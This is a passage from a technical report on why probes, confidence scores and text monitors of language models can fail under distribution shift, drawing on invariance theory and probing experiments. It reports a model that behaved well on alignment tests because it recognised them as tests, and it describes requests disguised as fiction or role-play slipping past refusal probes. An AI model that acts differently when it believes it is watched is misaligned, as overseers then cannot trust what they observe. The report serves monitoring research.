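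The other difficulty, which faster computers would not solve, is the choice of variables. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that pixels are the wrong variables for a causal analysis, because causation happens between the things in a photograph and not between its pixels. The same objection can be made about activations, since a single entry need not correspond to anything a person would name, and a feature may be spread over hundreds of entries.

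Invariant risk minimisation therefore learns the features as well. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best choice in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w has the lowest loss of any classifier on Φ, in every source environment e

Φ converts an input into a representation, w converts the representation into a prediction, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average outcome given the representation is the same in all environments, wherever their representations overlap. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same as invariance.

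The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero if rescaling would not help. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary accuracy.

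The new condition accepts some stable relations that invariant causal prediction rejects. In an example adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues, rainfall and the noise in the river's level both have a variance of 10 in one valley and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction rejects every subset of the features because prediction errors are larger in the second valley. But when rainfall is the only feature, its best weight is 1 in both valleys, so it satisfies the new condition. Ordinary regression on both features would rely almost entirely on the gauge, with a weight of 0.91 in the first valley and 0.95 in the second.

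### How many environments the theory requires

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case. The outcome depends linearly on some hidden stable features plus independent noise, and the observed input, with d dimensions, is a linear mixture of those features and others. Suppose a linear representation that keeps r independent dimensions gives an invariant predictor across the sources. The predictor is then invariant in every environment of the same family if the sources are varied enough and their number exceeds

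d − r + d/r

The theorem requires "at least" this many environments, but the definition of variety it relies on requires strictly more. With ten dimensions and a representation that keeps five, the formula gives seven, so the developer needs eight environments. With 4,096 dimensions and a representation that keeps half of them, the developer needs 2,051.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear representations.

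Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived a simpler condition for classification. In their model, stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while background features have a relation to it that varies. In the linear case, apart from degenerate exceptions, the best solution to the original objective uses only the stable features if and only if there are more environments than background features.

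With too few source environments, an unstable predictor can meet the constraint. Suppose one background feature predicts the label only in environment 1, and another predicts it equally well only in environment 2. Neither is stable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both environments. A classifier that adds the sum to the stable features meets the constraint and has a lower loss in both environments than one that uses the stable features alone, so it scores better on the objective. In a target environment where both background features have the opposite relation to the label, the sum pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer. A third source environment where neither feature predicts the label would have ruled the sum out.

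The two conditions can require very different numbers of environments. With ten stable features, 90 background features and a 100-dimensional input, the original theorem requires 101 environments for a representation that keeps exactly the stable features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues require 91. If the same 100 features produce a 10,000-dimensional input, the original theorem requires 10,991, while Rosenfeld and colleagues still require 91. Most developers have far fewer than 91. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the method fails below their threshold, whereas the original theorem doesn't cover cases below its own. With too few environments, a classifier that uses only background features can even beat the stable one in the source environments if those features predict the label strongly enough there.

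### Failures beyond the linear case

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs resembling the source data and all the features everywhere else. With many background features, it uses only the stable ones on almost every source input, so the penalty is close to zero and the predictor looks invariant. In a sufficiently different target, it uses all the features on nearly every input and behaves like a predictor trained without any penalty. If the background features reverse their relation to the label, it can be wrong on almost every input.

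This proves that the objective fails to exclude a bad predictor, but not that training would find one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction needs source environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Their counterexample has only two yes-or-no inputs, modelled on the coloured digits. The digit disagrees with the label 10 per cent of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees 20 per cent of the time in one source, 25 per cent in the other, and 90 per cent in the target.

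Kamath and colleagues calculated the loss, half the squared error, that each method would have with unlimited data. The third row shows the limit that the practical penalty approaches as λ grows.

| Method | Loss in source 1 | Loss in source 2 | Loss in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

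The penalty makes the predictor depend on colour more than ordinary training does. The predictor still satisfies the penalty because the derivative is an average, in which overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the predictor gives 0.96 when digit and colour both indicate 1, and 0.29 when only the digit does. In the target, the average label is 0 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. These errors offset each other, so the penalty is exactly zero.

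Collecting more environments of the same kind would not help, because the method picks the same predictor for any number of environments in which the colour disagrees with the label less than 28 per cent of the time. All three predictors in the table follow the digit when they have to output a label, so the harm is to confidence, not accuracy. This matters most to an operator who reads the score as a probability.

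The penalty does work on the coloured digits for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed it. In that data, the digit disagrees with the label 25 per cent of the time, and the colour is the stronger signal in both sources. In theory, the penalty reduces the target loss there from 0.985 to 0.375. Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the images, and these also did much better with the penalty. When the data used the rates from the counterexample, the networks did about equally badly with and without it. These experiments used small image classifiers, so results on real activations may differ.

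Exact invariance is also fragile when data are limited. In another two-input example, Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The strict version of the linear method then produced a predictor that always outputs zero, where before it had produced a useful one. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it, because finding the best value requires data from the target.

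### Which future shifts are covered

A developer who finds every invariant predictor may still choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments with two such predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other does slightly better in the source environments but worse in some possible target environments, where its loss approaches 0.50. The original objective selects the second. Each predictor has the same relation to the outcome in every environment, but the mix of inputs changes.

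Whether an invariance found in the sources also holds in the target depends on how the two are related. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that vary with a single parameter, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. If the probabilities change so smoothly that their values over any short range determine them everywhere, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the original definition, at least when inputs and labels take finitely many values. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many sources covering a quarter of the range may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside it. Source data cannot show whether the probabilities are smooth enough.

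Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, illustrate the danger with a pneumonia classifier. Developers trained it on chest X-rays from one hospital, and it did worse at others. Hospitals differed in their equipment, and departments differed in their imaging protocols, such as how often they took X-rays from front to back. If a developer had several source datasets from different machines but with the same protocols, a search for invariance could find a predictor that is stable across machines. But the developer would not learn from the search that new equipment is safe and a new protocol is not, and the predictor could be arbitrarily wrong at a hospital with a different protocol.

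Subbaswamy and Saria propose learning a partial causal graph from the pooled data, with the environment as one of its variables. The developer then lists the mechanisms that might change, including any that stayed the same across the source environments, and an algorithm searches for a predictor that is stable under those changes. Unlike a selection diagram, this graph does not have to be known in advance, but the developer still has to decide which mechanisms might change.

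## What the theory implies for probes and behavioural signals

Researchers developed transportability theory and invariant causal prediction for patients, genes and school pupils, so applying them to a language model takes further reasoning. The causal chain below, the argument that complete activations are stable, the example with features B and C, and the closing table of predictions were derived for this report. The theorems they rely on come from the works named alongside them.

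### Complete activations and complete prompts

A single answer from a language model has this causal graph:

environment → prompt → activations → output

The environment determines which prompts arrive. The weights turn the prompt into activations and the activations into probabilities for the next token, and a random draw picks the token. If the weights and sampling settings such as temperature stay fixed, only the mechanism that produces prompts can differ between source and target, so the selection diagram has one selection node, pointing into the prompt.

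Let h be the activations at one layer, taken at every token position. The path from the selection node to the next token y runs through them, so they block it:

P*(y | h) = P(y | h)

The complete text x of the prompt blocks the same path one step earlier, so P*(y | x) = P(y | x) as well. A predictor that uses the text is therefore invariant, just like one that uses the model's internals, so access to the internals gives a developer no automatic guarantee that the text alone would not give.

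Longer answers need one more step, because to write its second token the model uses what every layer computed for the prompt, including layers below the one that supplied h. The activations h still block every path if they determine those earlier results. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that they almost always do. If a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, two different prompts give different final activations at the last token with probability one. Exceptions, such as two vocabulary entries with exactly the same starting vector, would have to be built on purpose. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. Since the model computes its final activations from those at any earlier layer, the activations at that layer must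 differ too, and so they identify the prompt.

The proof also yields an algorithm for recovering the prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The algorithm tries vocabulary items in the first position until the computed activation matches the observed one, then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to behaviour by showing that a model's complete output probabilities also almost surely identify the prompt. It notes that the proofs assume exact numbers, whereas real models store rounded ones. With that caveat, the complete prompt, the complete activations and the complete output probabilities all carry the same information.

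None of this helps a developer much in practice. Long prompts rarely repeat, so nobody can estimate a separate probability for each one, and a predictor has to treat many different activations as alike. Information can also be present in the activations but hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction about prompts, where the activations determine the prompt uniquely but computing it efficiently is hard.

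### What a probe discards

A linear probe replaces thousands of numbers with one score, z = φ(h). Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, showed what this does to invariance. For activations that take separate values, their formula becomes

P*(y | z) = Σ P(y | h) P*(h) / Σ P*(h)

where both sums run over the activations that receive the score z. The result is an average of outcome probabilities, weighted by how common each activation is in the target. The probabilities P(y | h) are the same everywhere, but the weights are not.

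Suppose a probe predicts refusals and gives the same high score to two kinds of harmful request. The model refuses blunt requests 95 per cent of the time and requests disguised as fiction 15 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the high-scoring prompts in the source distribution are blunt, a high score means an 87 per cent chance of refusal. If users then learn to disguise requests as fiction and only 40 per cent of high-scoring prompts are blunt, the same score means a 47 per cent chance, even though the model and its response to any particular prompt have not changed.

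A probe fails this way only when activations with the same score have different outcome probabilities and the mix of those activations changes. A probe that captured everything in the activations relevant to the outcome would be safe under any change of prompts, even if it discarded everything else. Johansson and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the representation φ be invertible. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses a weaker condition, statistical sufficiency, and notes that even a representation that fails it may stay invariant for some targets. A probe can therefore transfer well to one new dataset by luck.

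A linear probe discards most of an activation's dimensions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the probe-invisible subspace as the set of directions that every probe in a family ignores. For one linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions, and for ten probes it still has at least 4,086. Most of these directions may be unrelated to the outcome, but we cannot tell this from accuracy on source data. In the untrained network that Kutluozen and colleagues simulated, a linear readout recovered the two hidden variables almost perfectly, but those variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the features.

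Behavioural signals lose information in the same way. Token entropy reduces the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary to one number, and a text monitor reduces a whole transcript to one score. The formula applies to them with the text x in place of h.

Checking that scores in service have the same distribution as scores in testing can miss the problem. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which this check passes and the classifier is wrong every time. Each case has two features, and the label is positive when the second is above zero. The two features always have opposite signs in the source data, so a classifier can use either one and make no mistakes. In the target data they always have the same sign, so a classifier fitted to the first feature gets every case wrong, although each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution as in the source. An operator with labelled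 source data and unlabelled target data cannot tell which feature is the right one. The Paris probe, which scored false negated statements above true ones, failed in much the same way.

### Other ways to lose the guarantee

So far we have assumed that the outcome is the model's own output, but this is not true of many labels. For example, "The prime minister is a woman" may be true one year and false the next. With fixed weights, the same text produces the same activations in both years, so no probe can detect the change. In causal terms, the environment has a second arrow that goes directly into the label. Arithmetic is safer because the prompt and output together determine whether an answer is correct. Misuse labels can have the same problem as the prime minister example if they refer to intent, because a toxicology student and a poisoner can send the same question.

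Tools let distribution shift enter after the model has read the prompt. When a model searches the web or queries a database, the contents of that source may differ between testing and deployment. Complete activations taken after the result arrives still block the path to the next token, but a probe that reads only the prompt has no access to the result.

Behavioural signals have an advantage over probes when the weights change, because a weight change can alter a model's activations without altering its outputs. Lee and Kondor consider two models that give identical output scores on every input. Under mild conditions, the models' final-layer activations are the same up to an invertible change of coordinates. In the simplest case, a developer swaps the first two entries of every final activation and swaps the matching weights in the output layer. The outputs stay the same, so a confidence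 score or a text monitor gives the same result as before, but a probe that read the first entry now reads what used to be the second.

Someone who knows the change of coordinates can convert the probe. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) estimated such conversions between 11 models by fitting a linear map to their activations on the same prompts. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54 per cent of the effect of the target model's own tool for inducing refusals, and between 16 and 77 per cent of the gain from its tool for improving correctness. Real model replacements also change behaviour, and then a behavioural signal can mislead too, because two models may issue the same denial when only one is lying.

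Finally, a fitted rule may need to change even when P(y | x) stays the same, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. A learner with limited data favours a simple function that fits where source inputs are common but may be wrong where they are rare. Long documents and conversations with many turns are typical examples of rare inputs, and Kramár and colleagues point out that language models themselves struggle with both.

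The standard protection is overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target has at least some minimum probability in the source. Overlap becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows, so developers face a trade-off. The complete activations are invariant, but almost no target activation has a close match in the source. If the activations are reduced to a one-number score, nearly every target score also occurs in the source, but the score's meaning can change.

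### A background feature that is easier to read

A probe can pick up the wrong feature even when the right one is present in the same activations. Suppose an internal feature C is 1 half the time, and the outcome occurs with probability 0.9 when C is 1 and 0.1 when C is 0. C is a causal feature, meaning that changing it in an experiment changes the output. A second feature, B, is a background feature, which tends to agree with C but has no influence on the outcome. The probe can read B exactly, but its reading of C is correct only 80 per cent of the time, whatever the values of B and C.

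If a predictor matches C a fraction a of the time, it gets the outcome right with probability

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

| Predictor | B agrees with C 95% of the time (source) | B agrees with C 50% of the time | B agrees with C 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| Noisy reading of C | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Exact reading of C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who trains on the source and selects for accuracy will choose B over the noisy reading of C. A probe given both makes the same decisions as it would with B alone, because B is the better evidence about C in the source and the probe follows it when the two disagree. The probe therefore has the accuracies in the first row.

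The last row suggests that improving the probe's reading of C is one remedy. Training favours B only because the probe reads C badly. If the probe read C correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, ordinary training would favour C without a second environment. A better layer, a better token position or more training data could therefore improve robustness, as long as the change improves the reading of C and not of B.

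The other remedy is contrasting data. Suppose the developer adds an equal amount of data in which B agrees with C only half the time. Over the pooled data, B matches C 72.5 per cent of the time and predicts the outcome correctly 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than the noisy reading of C. Ordinary training then produces a model that follows the reading of C when it disagrees with B. Invariant causal prediction would also reject B, by a more formal test, because a positive B implies an 86 per cent chance of the outcome in one source and 50 per cent in the other. But if B agrees with C 95 per cent of the time in both sources, the data provide no contrast for either method to use.

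Real probes seem to read a mixture of both kinds of feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a True/False probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by about 12 per cent. Switching off features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number that only the probe used and 1 per cent for random ones.

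This shows that a developer has to intervene to tell the two kinds of feature apart, because looking at the probe's weights is not enough. The probe-only features may still be useful predictors.

One can also use interventions to find the part of the activation where changes alter the output, and fit a probe only to that part. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) did this for models that judge whether code is correct. When the programming language changed, this probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 AUROC on Qwen3-Coder, but on gpt-oss no method was clearly ahead. The gain is uneven across models and small compared with the gap in the table.

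The noisy reading of C stays 74 per cent accurate, but its relation to the outcome is not strictly invariant, which the table does not show. If C is 1 in only a tenth of cases, a positive reading is wrong more often than it is right. Given a positive reading, the chance that C is 1 falls from 80 to 31 per cent, and the chance of the outcome falls from 74 to 35 per cent. Probes share this weakness because a probe's reading is an effect of the feature it measures.

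### Signals that are effects of the outcome

The direction of causation depends on what the signal is meant to predict. Activations recorded before an answer are causes of that answer. If the target is the user's intent, the activations are effects, because intent shapes the prompt and the prompt determines the activations. The same probe score can therefore be a cause of a refusal and an effect of the malicious intent behind the request. When the target is whether the model lied, its replies to follow-up questions asked after the suspected lie are also effects of the target.

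Schölkopf and colleagues use handwriting to explain why the direction matters. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces an image. The mechanism, P(image | digit), should not change if people start writing more sevens, but P(digit | image), which a classifier needs, does change. They recommend modelling the mechanism and then applying Bayes' rule with the new base rate.

For an alarm with a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flag is right, also known as its precision:

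precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate. An alarm that detects 90 per cent of cases and has 1 per cent false alarms multiplies the odds by 90. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds go from 1 to 9 against to 10 to 1 in favour, so a flag is right 91 per cent of the time. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a flag is right 8 per cent of the time. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) works out the case in between for a detector of AI-generated media with the same two rates: at 1 per cent, about 48 per cent of flags are right.

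*HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from tools that check citations for fabrication. If 2 per cent of citations are fabricated, only 4 per cent of those GPT-5.1 flags are actually fabricated, but the tools rank in the same order at every base rate. Because precision depends on the base rate, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict what language models will do, reports precision at a stated base rate instead of the base rate in its test set.

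An operator can sometimes estimate the new base rate without any labels. The share of traffic that sets off the alarm is q = πd + (1 − π)f, which gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

If 1.9 per cent of traffic sets off the alarm described above, the base rate is about 1 per cent. Being able to estimate the base rate this way is an advantage of signals whose mechanism is stable, but when cases are rare the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate in deployment is 1.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the same 1.9 per cent implies a base rate of 0.45 per cent, and the precision is 21 per cent instead of 48.

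With a cause, the probability of the outcome given the signal is stable and the error rates change, which is the reverse of what happens with an effect. Suppose a signal reads the cause C exactly, and C becomes rarer, falling from half of all cases to a tenth. A positive reading still means a 90 per cent chance of the outcome, but the share of outcomes that the signal misses rises from 10 to 50 per cent, because half of all outcomes now occur when C is 0.

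Most probes probably read some of each. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) makes the same observation about prediction problems in general: the inputs may include causes of the outcome, effects of it, and variables that merely share a hidden cause with it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows how to use causes and effects together when the environment changes only the causes. Its assumptions imply that

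P(y | c, e) ∝ P(y | c) P(e | y)

where c is the cause and e the effect. Neither factor depends on the environment. Suppose the effect is the alarm above and the cause is an exact reading of C. A flag then means a 99.9 per cent chance of the outcome when C is 1 and 91 per cent when C is 0, however common either value becomes. A monitor that combined a reading taken before the answer with a check made afterwards could aim for this, provided that the effect depends on the outcome alone and not also on C. That proviso is hard to meet inside one network, where later activations depend on almost everything that came before.

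### What probing and intervention can establish

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research often claims more than its experiments support. They use Pearl's three-level causal ladder to sort questions, with refusal as their running example.

A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations establishes an association. It shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not whether the model uses what the probe reads. An experimenter who overwrites the activations and sees more refusals has shown that the intervention has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism or that the effect will appear with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Claims at the top level concern a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful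 request it complied with. Supporting such a claim requires a model of everything that would have stayed the same. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next, and applying any of these findings to new inputs requires further assumptions, which researchers can state using transportability theory.

Joshi and colleagues describe an older example in which a probe could read parts of speech from the language model BERT with over 97 per cent accuracy, yet removing the information the probe used had little effect on how well BERT predicted words. They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure is rough because language models did most of the classification, with some human checking.

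Their argument is about explaining models and applies only partly to monitoring. An operator who wants a reliable alarm does not need to know that the model uses the feature. In the simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, predicting from an effect of the outcome produced fewer errors in the target than predicting from the complete set of direct causes. Evidence from interventions helps because it separates features like C from features like B. However, an alarm can be stable without such evidence, and the evidence does not guarantee stability, since a causal feature may become harder to read on unfamiliar inputs.

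The pragmatic objection is that researchers can skip much of this and measure what works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges a method by a proxy task, a measurable task chosen so that success on it would be evidence of progress on the real goal. The paper's best example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They did not have to prove that the direction was the model's unique representation of being tested to get this result.

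They also found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data. They had expected an improvement because a classifier that people can interpret should be more robust. The result came from a proxy task, after months of work on other metrics from which they learned little.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail on the real goal. B would pass any test set drawn from the source and still fail on the real goal. They interpret the sparse autoencoder failure the same way, as predictable because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. But they offered this interpretation after the result was known, and they acknowledge that using the framework to predict failures in advance remains future work.

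The reply is right about the logic, but it also implies that a pragmatist can rule out B without drawing a graph, by adding a test set in which B and C disagree. For shifts that a developer can sample beforehand, direct testing takes less work than applying causal theory and does not depend on a diagram being correct. The two positions differ over shifts that nobody can sample, such as next year's jailbreaks or a kind of deception that no current model shows. For those shifts, a test score alone can't show whether a signal will remain valid, so the developer has to rely on an assumption about which mechanisms will stay the same.

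### Predictions by signal and shift

The table lists the derivations' predictions for each kind of signal. Each column changes one factor and holds the others fixed, whereas in real deployments several usually change at once. The predictions for unfamiliar inputs are the weakest, because the theory mostly provides no guarantees for them. Even for these inputs, a fixed threshold is likely to fail before the ranking does.

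| Signal | A background feature changes its relation to the outcome | The base rate changes | Inputs fall outside the fitted range | The model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted in one source | Loses accuracy and can fall below chance | Ranking largely holds; precision moves | No guarantee; threshold likely to fail before ranking | Fails until somebody refits or converts it |
| Probe fitted in contrasting sources | Holds if the sources separated the background feature from the cause | Ranking largely holds; precision moves | No guarantee beyond the range the sources cover | Fails until somebody refits or converts it |
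| Probe on a causal feature | Holds, often with lower accuracy in the source | Precision moves unless the reading is nearly exact | Holds while the feature stays readable and the model still uses it | Experimenters must locate the feature again |
| Confidence score | Holds if the model's own confidence does not depend on the background feature | Ranking largely holds; precision moves | Depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its errors there | Needs no refitting, but its threshold may be wrong |
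| Text monitor | Holds if the text reveals the cause and the monitor relies on it | Ranking largely holds; precision moves | Depends on the monitor's own training | Same text gets the same score, even if the outcome differs |
| Effect of the outcome, such as replies to follow-up questions | Holds while the outcome leaves the same trace | Error rates hold; precision follows Bayes' rule | Fails if new kinds of case leave a different trace | No guarantee; training can alter or remove the trace |

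## Experiments that reverse a misleading correlation

When a monitor fails in deployment, many things have usually changed at once, so it is hard to tell which background feature it relied on. A controlled experiment can isolate one such feature. The usual design takes a feature that should not matter, such as sentence structure, and builds training data in which it nearly always agrees with the label. One test set keeps that agreement, another removes it and a third reverses it, and all three have the same share of positive labels. A probe that relies on the right feature should score about the same on all three, while one that relies only on the background feature should fail as B did in the earlier example.

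### Grammatical number and sentence structure

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, used this design with several small open models. In one task, the probe must classify the subject of a phrase as singular or plural. The two environments are simple phrases, such as "The grandfather", and phrases with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95 per cent of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95 per cent of plural subjects were in phrases with a relative clause, so only about 30 of the 600 training phrases broke the pattern.

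The accuracies on Google's Gemma-2B were:

| Method | Structure matches number 95% of the time, as in training | Matches 50% of the time | Matches 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 92.5% | 51.2% | 9.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 92.5% | 51.0% | 8.9% |
| CARE, shared direction | 94.3% | 82.0% | 68.5% |
| CARE, shared direction plus residual | 93.3% | 54.3% | 12.8% |

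A probe that used only sentence structure would score 95, 50 and 5 per cent. The ordinary probe's three scores are very close to these, and imply that it was right on about 97 per cent of phrases that followed the training pattern and about 5 per cent of those that broke it. The same calculation for CARE's shared direction gives about 96 and 68 per cent, so CARE still depends on structure, but far less.

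CARE stands for Context-Aided Representation Extraction. It fits a shared direction for all environments and a residual direction for each one, and predicts

p = σ(w₀ · h + r_e · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w₀ is the shared direction, r_e is the residual for environment e and b is a constant. The method gives w₀ and r_e length 1 and forces them to be perpendicular, so a residual cannot repeat what the shared direction already captures. Training minimises

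a · L(w₀ · h + r_e · h + b) + c · L(r_e · h) + λ · Ω

where L is the average classification loss over the environments. The term weighted by c makes each residual predict the label by itself, and Ω is an optional invariance penalty on the shared direction. Once training is finished, a developer can use the shared direction alone, or add the residual if the environment of the new input is known.

Karlekar and colleagues chose the weights a, c and λ on held-out data with the same 95 per cent correlation as the training data, so they tuned without using the shifted test sets. Across three tasks, four models and several test mixtures, one version of CARE had significantly the highest accuracy in 28 of 30 comparisons.

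The other tasks were recognising harmful requests and recognising toxic statements about demographic groups. The harmful-request task had two environments, plain prompts and prompts disguised with role-play or hypotheticals. In training, harmful requests were nearly always disguised and harmless ones nearly always plain. On the test with this pattern reversed, Gemma-2B's ordinary probe scored 46.5 per cent and CARE's shared direction scored 81.5 per cent.

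Qwen2.5-7B was much harder. At layer 10, the shared direction fell from 95.9 per cent on the matched test to 44.5 per cent on the reversed one, which is below chance. The ordinary probe did even worse, at 33.6 per cent. At layer 15, CARE reached 51.5 per cent. A developer could not have predicted this from the matched scores, since Qwen's were as good as Gemma's.

The shared direction also transferred to new data. On 400 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark not used in training, Gemma-2B's shared direction had an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best competing method. On Qwen, the lead was only about 3 percentage points. For toxicity, Karlekar and colleagues tested five groups absent from training, such as Muslims and Native Americans, in three model settings. The shared direction had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 15 cases.

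One result from WildGuard suggests that a feature with a strong causal effect on behaviour can still make a poor probe. The comparison included a published refusal direction, which its developers had selected for that effect. It was among the best at making Gemma-2B refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, but as a detector it scored exactly 50 per cent. The test set was balanced, so every prompt probably fell on the same side of the threshold. If so, the direction might still rank prompts usefully. But a developer who used it with its existing threshold would have done no better than chance.

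### Why the invariance penalties helped so little

Three of the competing methods were designed for this kind of problem: invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments, and one that gives extra weight to the environment with the highest loss. On the Gemma-2B agreement task, none of the three scored above 11 per cent when the correlation reversed.

The likely reason is that sentence structure is equally predictive in both environments, so the penalties do not discourage a probe from relying on it. Suppose a probe uses only sentence structure, and assigns a 95 per cent probability of a plural to every phrase with a relative clause and 5 per cent to every simple phrase. It is right 95 per cent of the time in both environments, its average loss is 0.20 in both, and rescaling its predictions would not reduce the loss in either. The probe is therefore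 invariant by all of these criteria.

Penalties of this kind need environments that differ in how well the background feature predicts the label. Here the environment was the background feature, so the feature never varied within an environment. If structure had matched number 95 per cent of the time in one training set and 70 per cent in another, the best structure-only probe for the pooled data would have had a loss of 0.27 on the first and 0.66 on the second, giving the penalties a difference to act on. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory of invariance penalties, but it illustrates a natural mistake, grouping the data by the suspected nuisance feature and expecting the penalty to remove it.

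A developer who knows what the nuisance is could give the 30 or so exceptions more weight until number and structure were unrelated in the training data. The comparison does not include this simpler option.

It is less clear why CARE did so well. The agreement run on Gemma-2B used no invariance penalty, so the gain came from splitting the direction into a shared direction and residuals. The residuals seem to have absorbed the sentence structure, since adding them back lowers accuracy almost to that of an ordinary probe. The order of fitting also matters. A variant that fitted the shared direction before the residuals scored 9.4 per cent on the reversed test, presumably because the shared direction had already absorbed the sentence structure.

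Correct environment labels seem to matter little. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE on the agreement task after flipping a random half of the environment labels, so that the labels carried no information. On the reversed test, the shared direction's score fell from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent on Ministral-3B and rose from 83.5 to 88.0 per cent on GPT-2. They rightly present this as a sign of robustness to labelling errors, but it also means that knowledge of the environments cannot explain most of the gain.

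The ordinary probes may also have been poor. On GPT-2's layer 10, CARE's shared direction scored 99.4 per cent on the matched test, while the ordinary probe scored 93.2. The shared direction is a linear probe, so ordinary training could have produced it, and it would have done better on the ordinary probe's own data. This fits the earlier argument that a probe stops relying on a background feature once it detects the right one well enough. Some of CARE's advantage may come from detecting grammatical number better, rather than from its special treatment of environments.

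Two of CARE's explicit penalties helped a little, raising the shared direction's average accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on held-out data from the training distribution. The invariant risk minimisation penalty lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and the tuning procedure never selected that penalty.

### Lie probes when truth conflicts with something else

In most lie-detection datasets, any misleading correlation is an accident of how researchers built the dataset. If the true answers are also the likely and obedient ones, a probe can learn to detect truth, likelihood or obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separates these by testing already trained probes on data in which truth conflicts with likelihood or obedience.

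The likelihood test shows the model a series of wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so that a false answer becomes the more likely continuation. The persona belief test uses a system prompt describing a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so. The compliance test adds a formatting rule. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

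The study also includes 8,916 answers that three models wrote either as the default assistant or as one of 15 personas who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. If each answer is scored under the prompt that produced it, only the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a detector could separate true from false using the prompt alone. The harder version places both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt.

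The table gives the AUROC of eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Persona, own prompts | Persona, same prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
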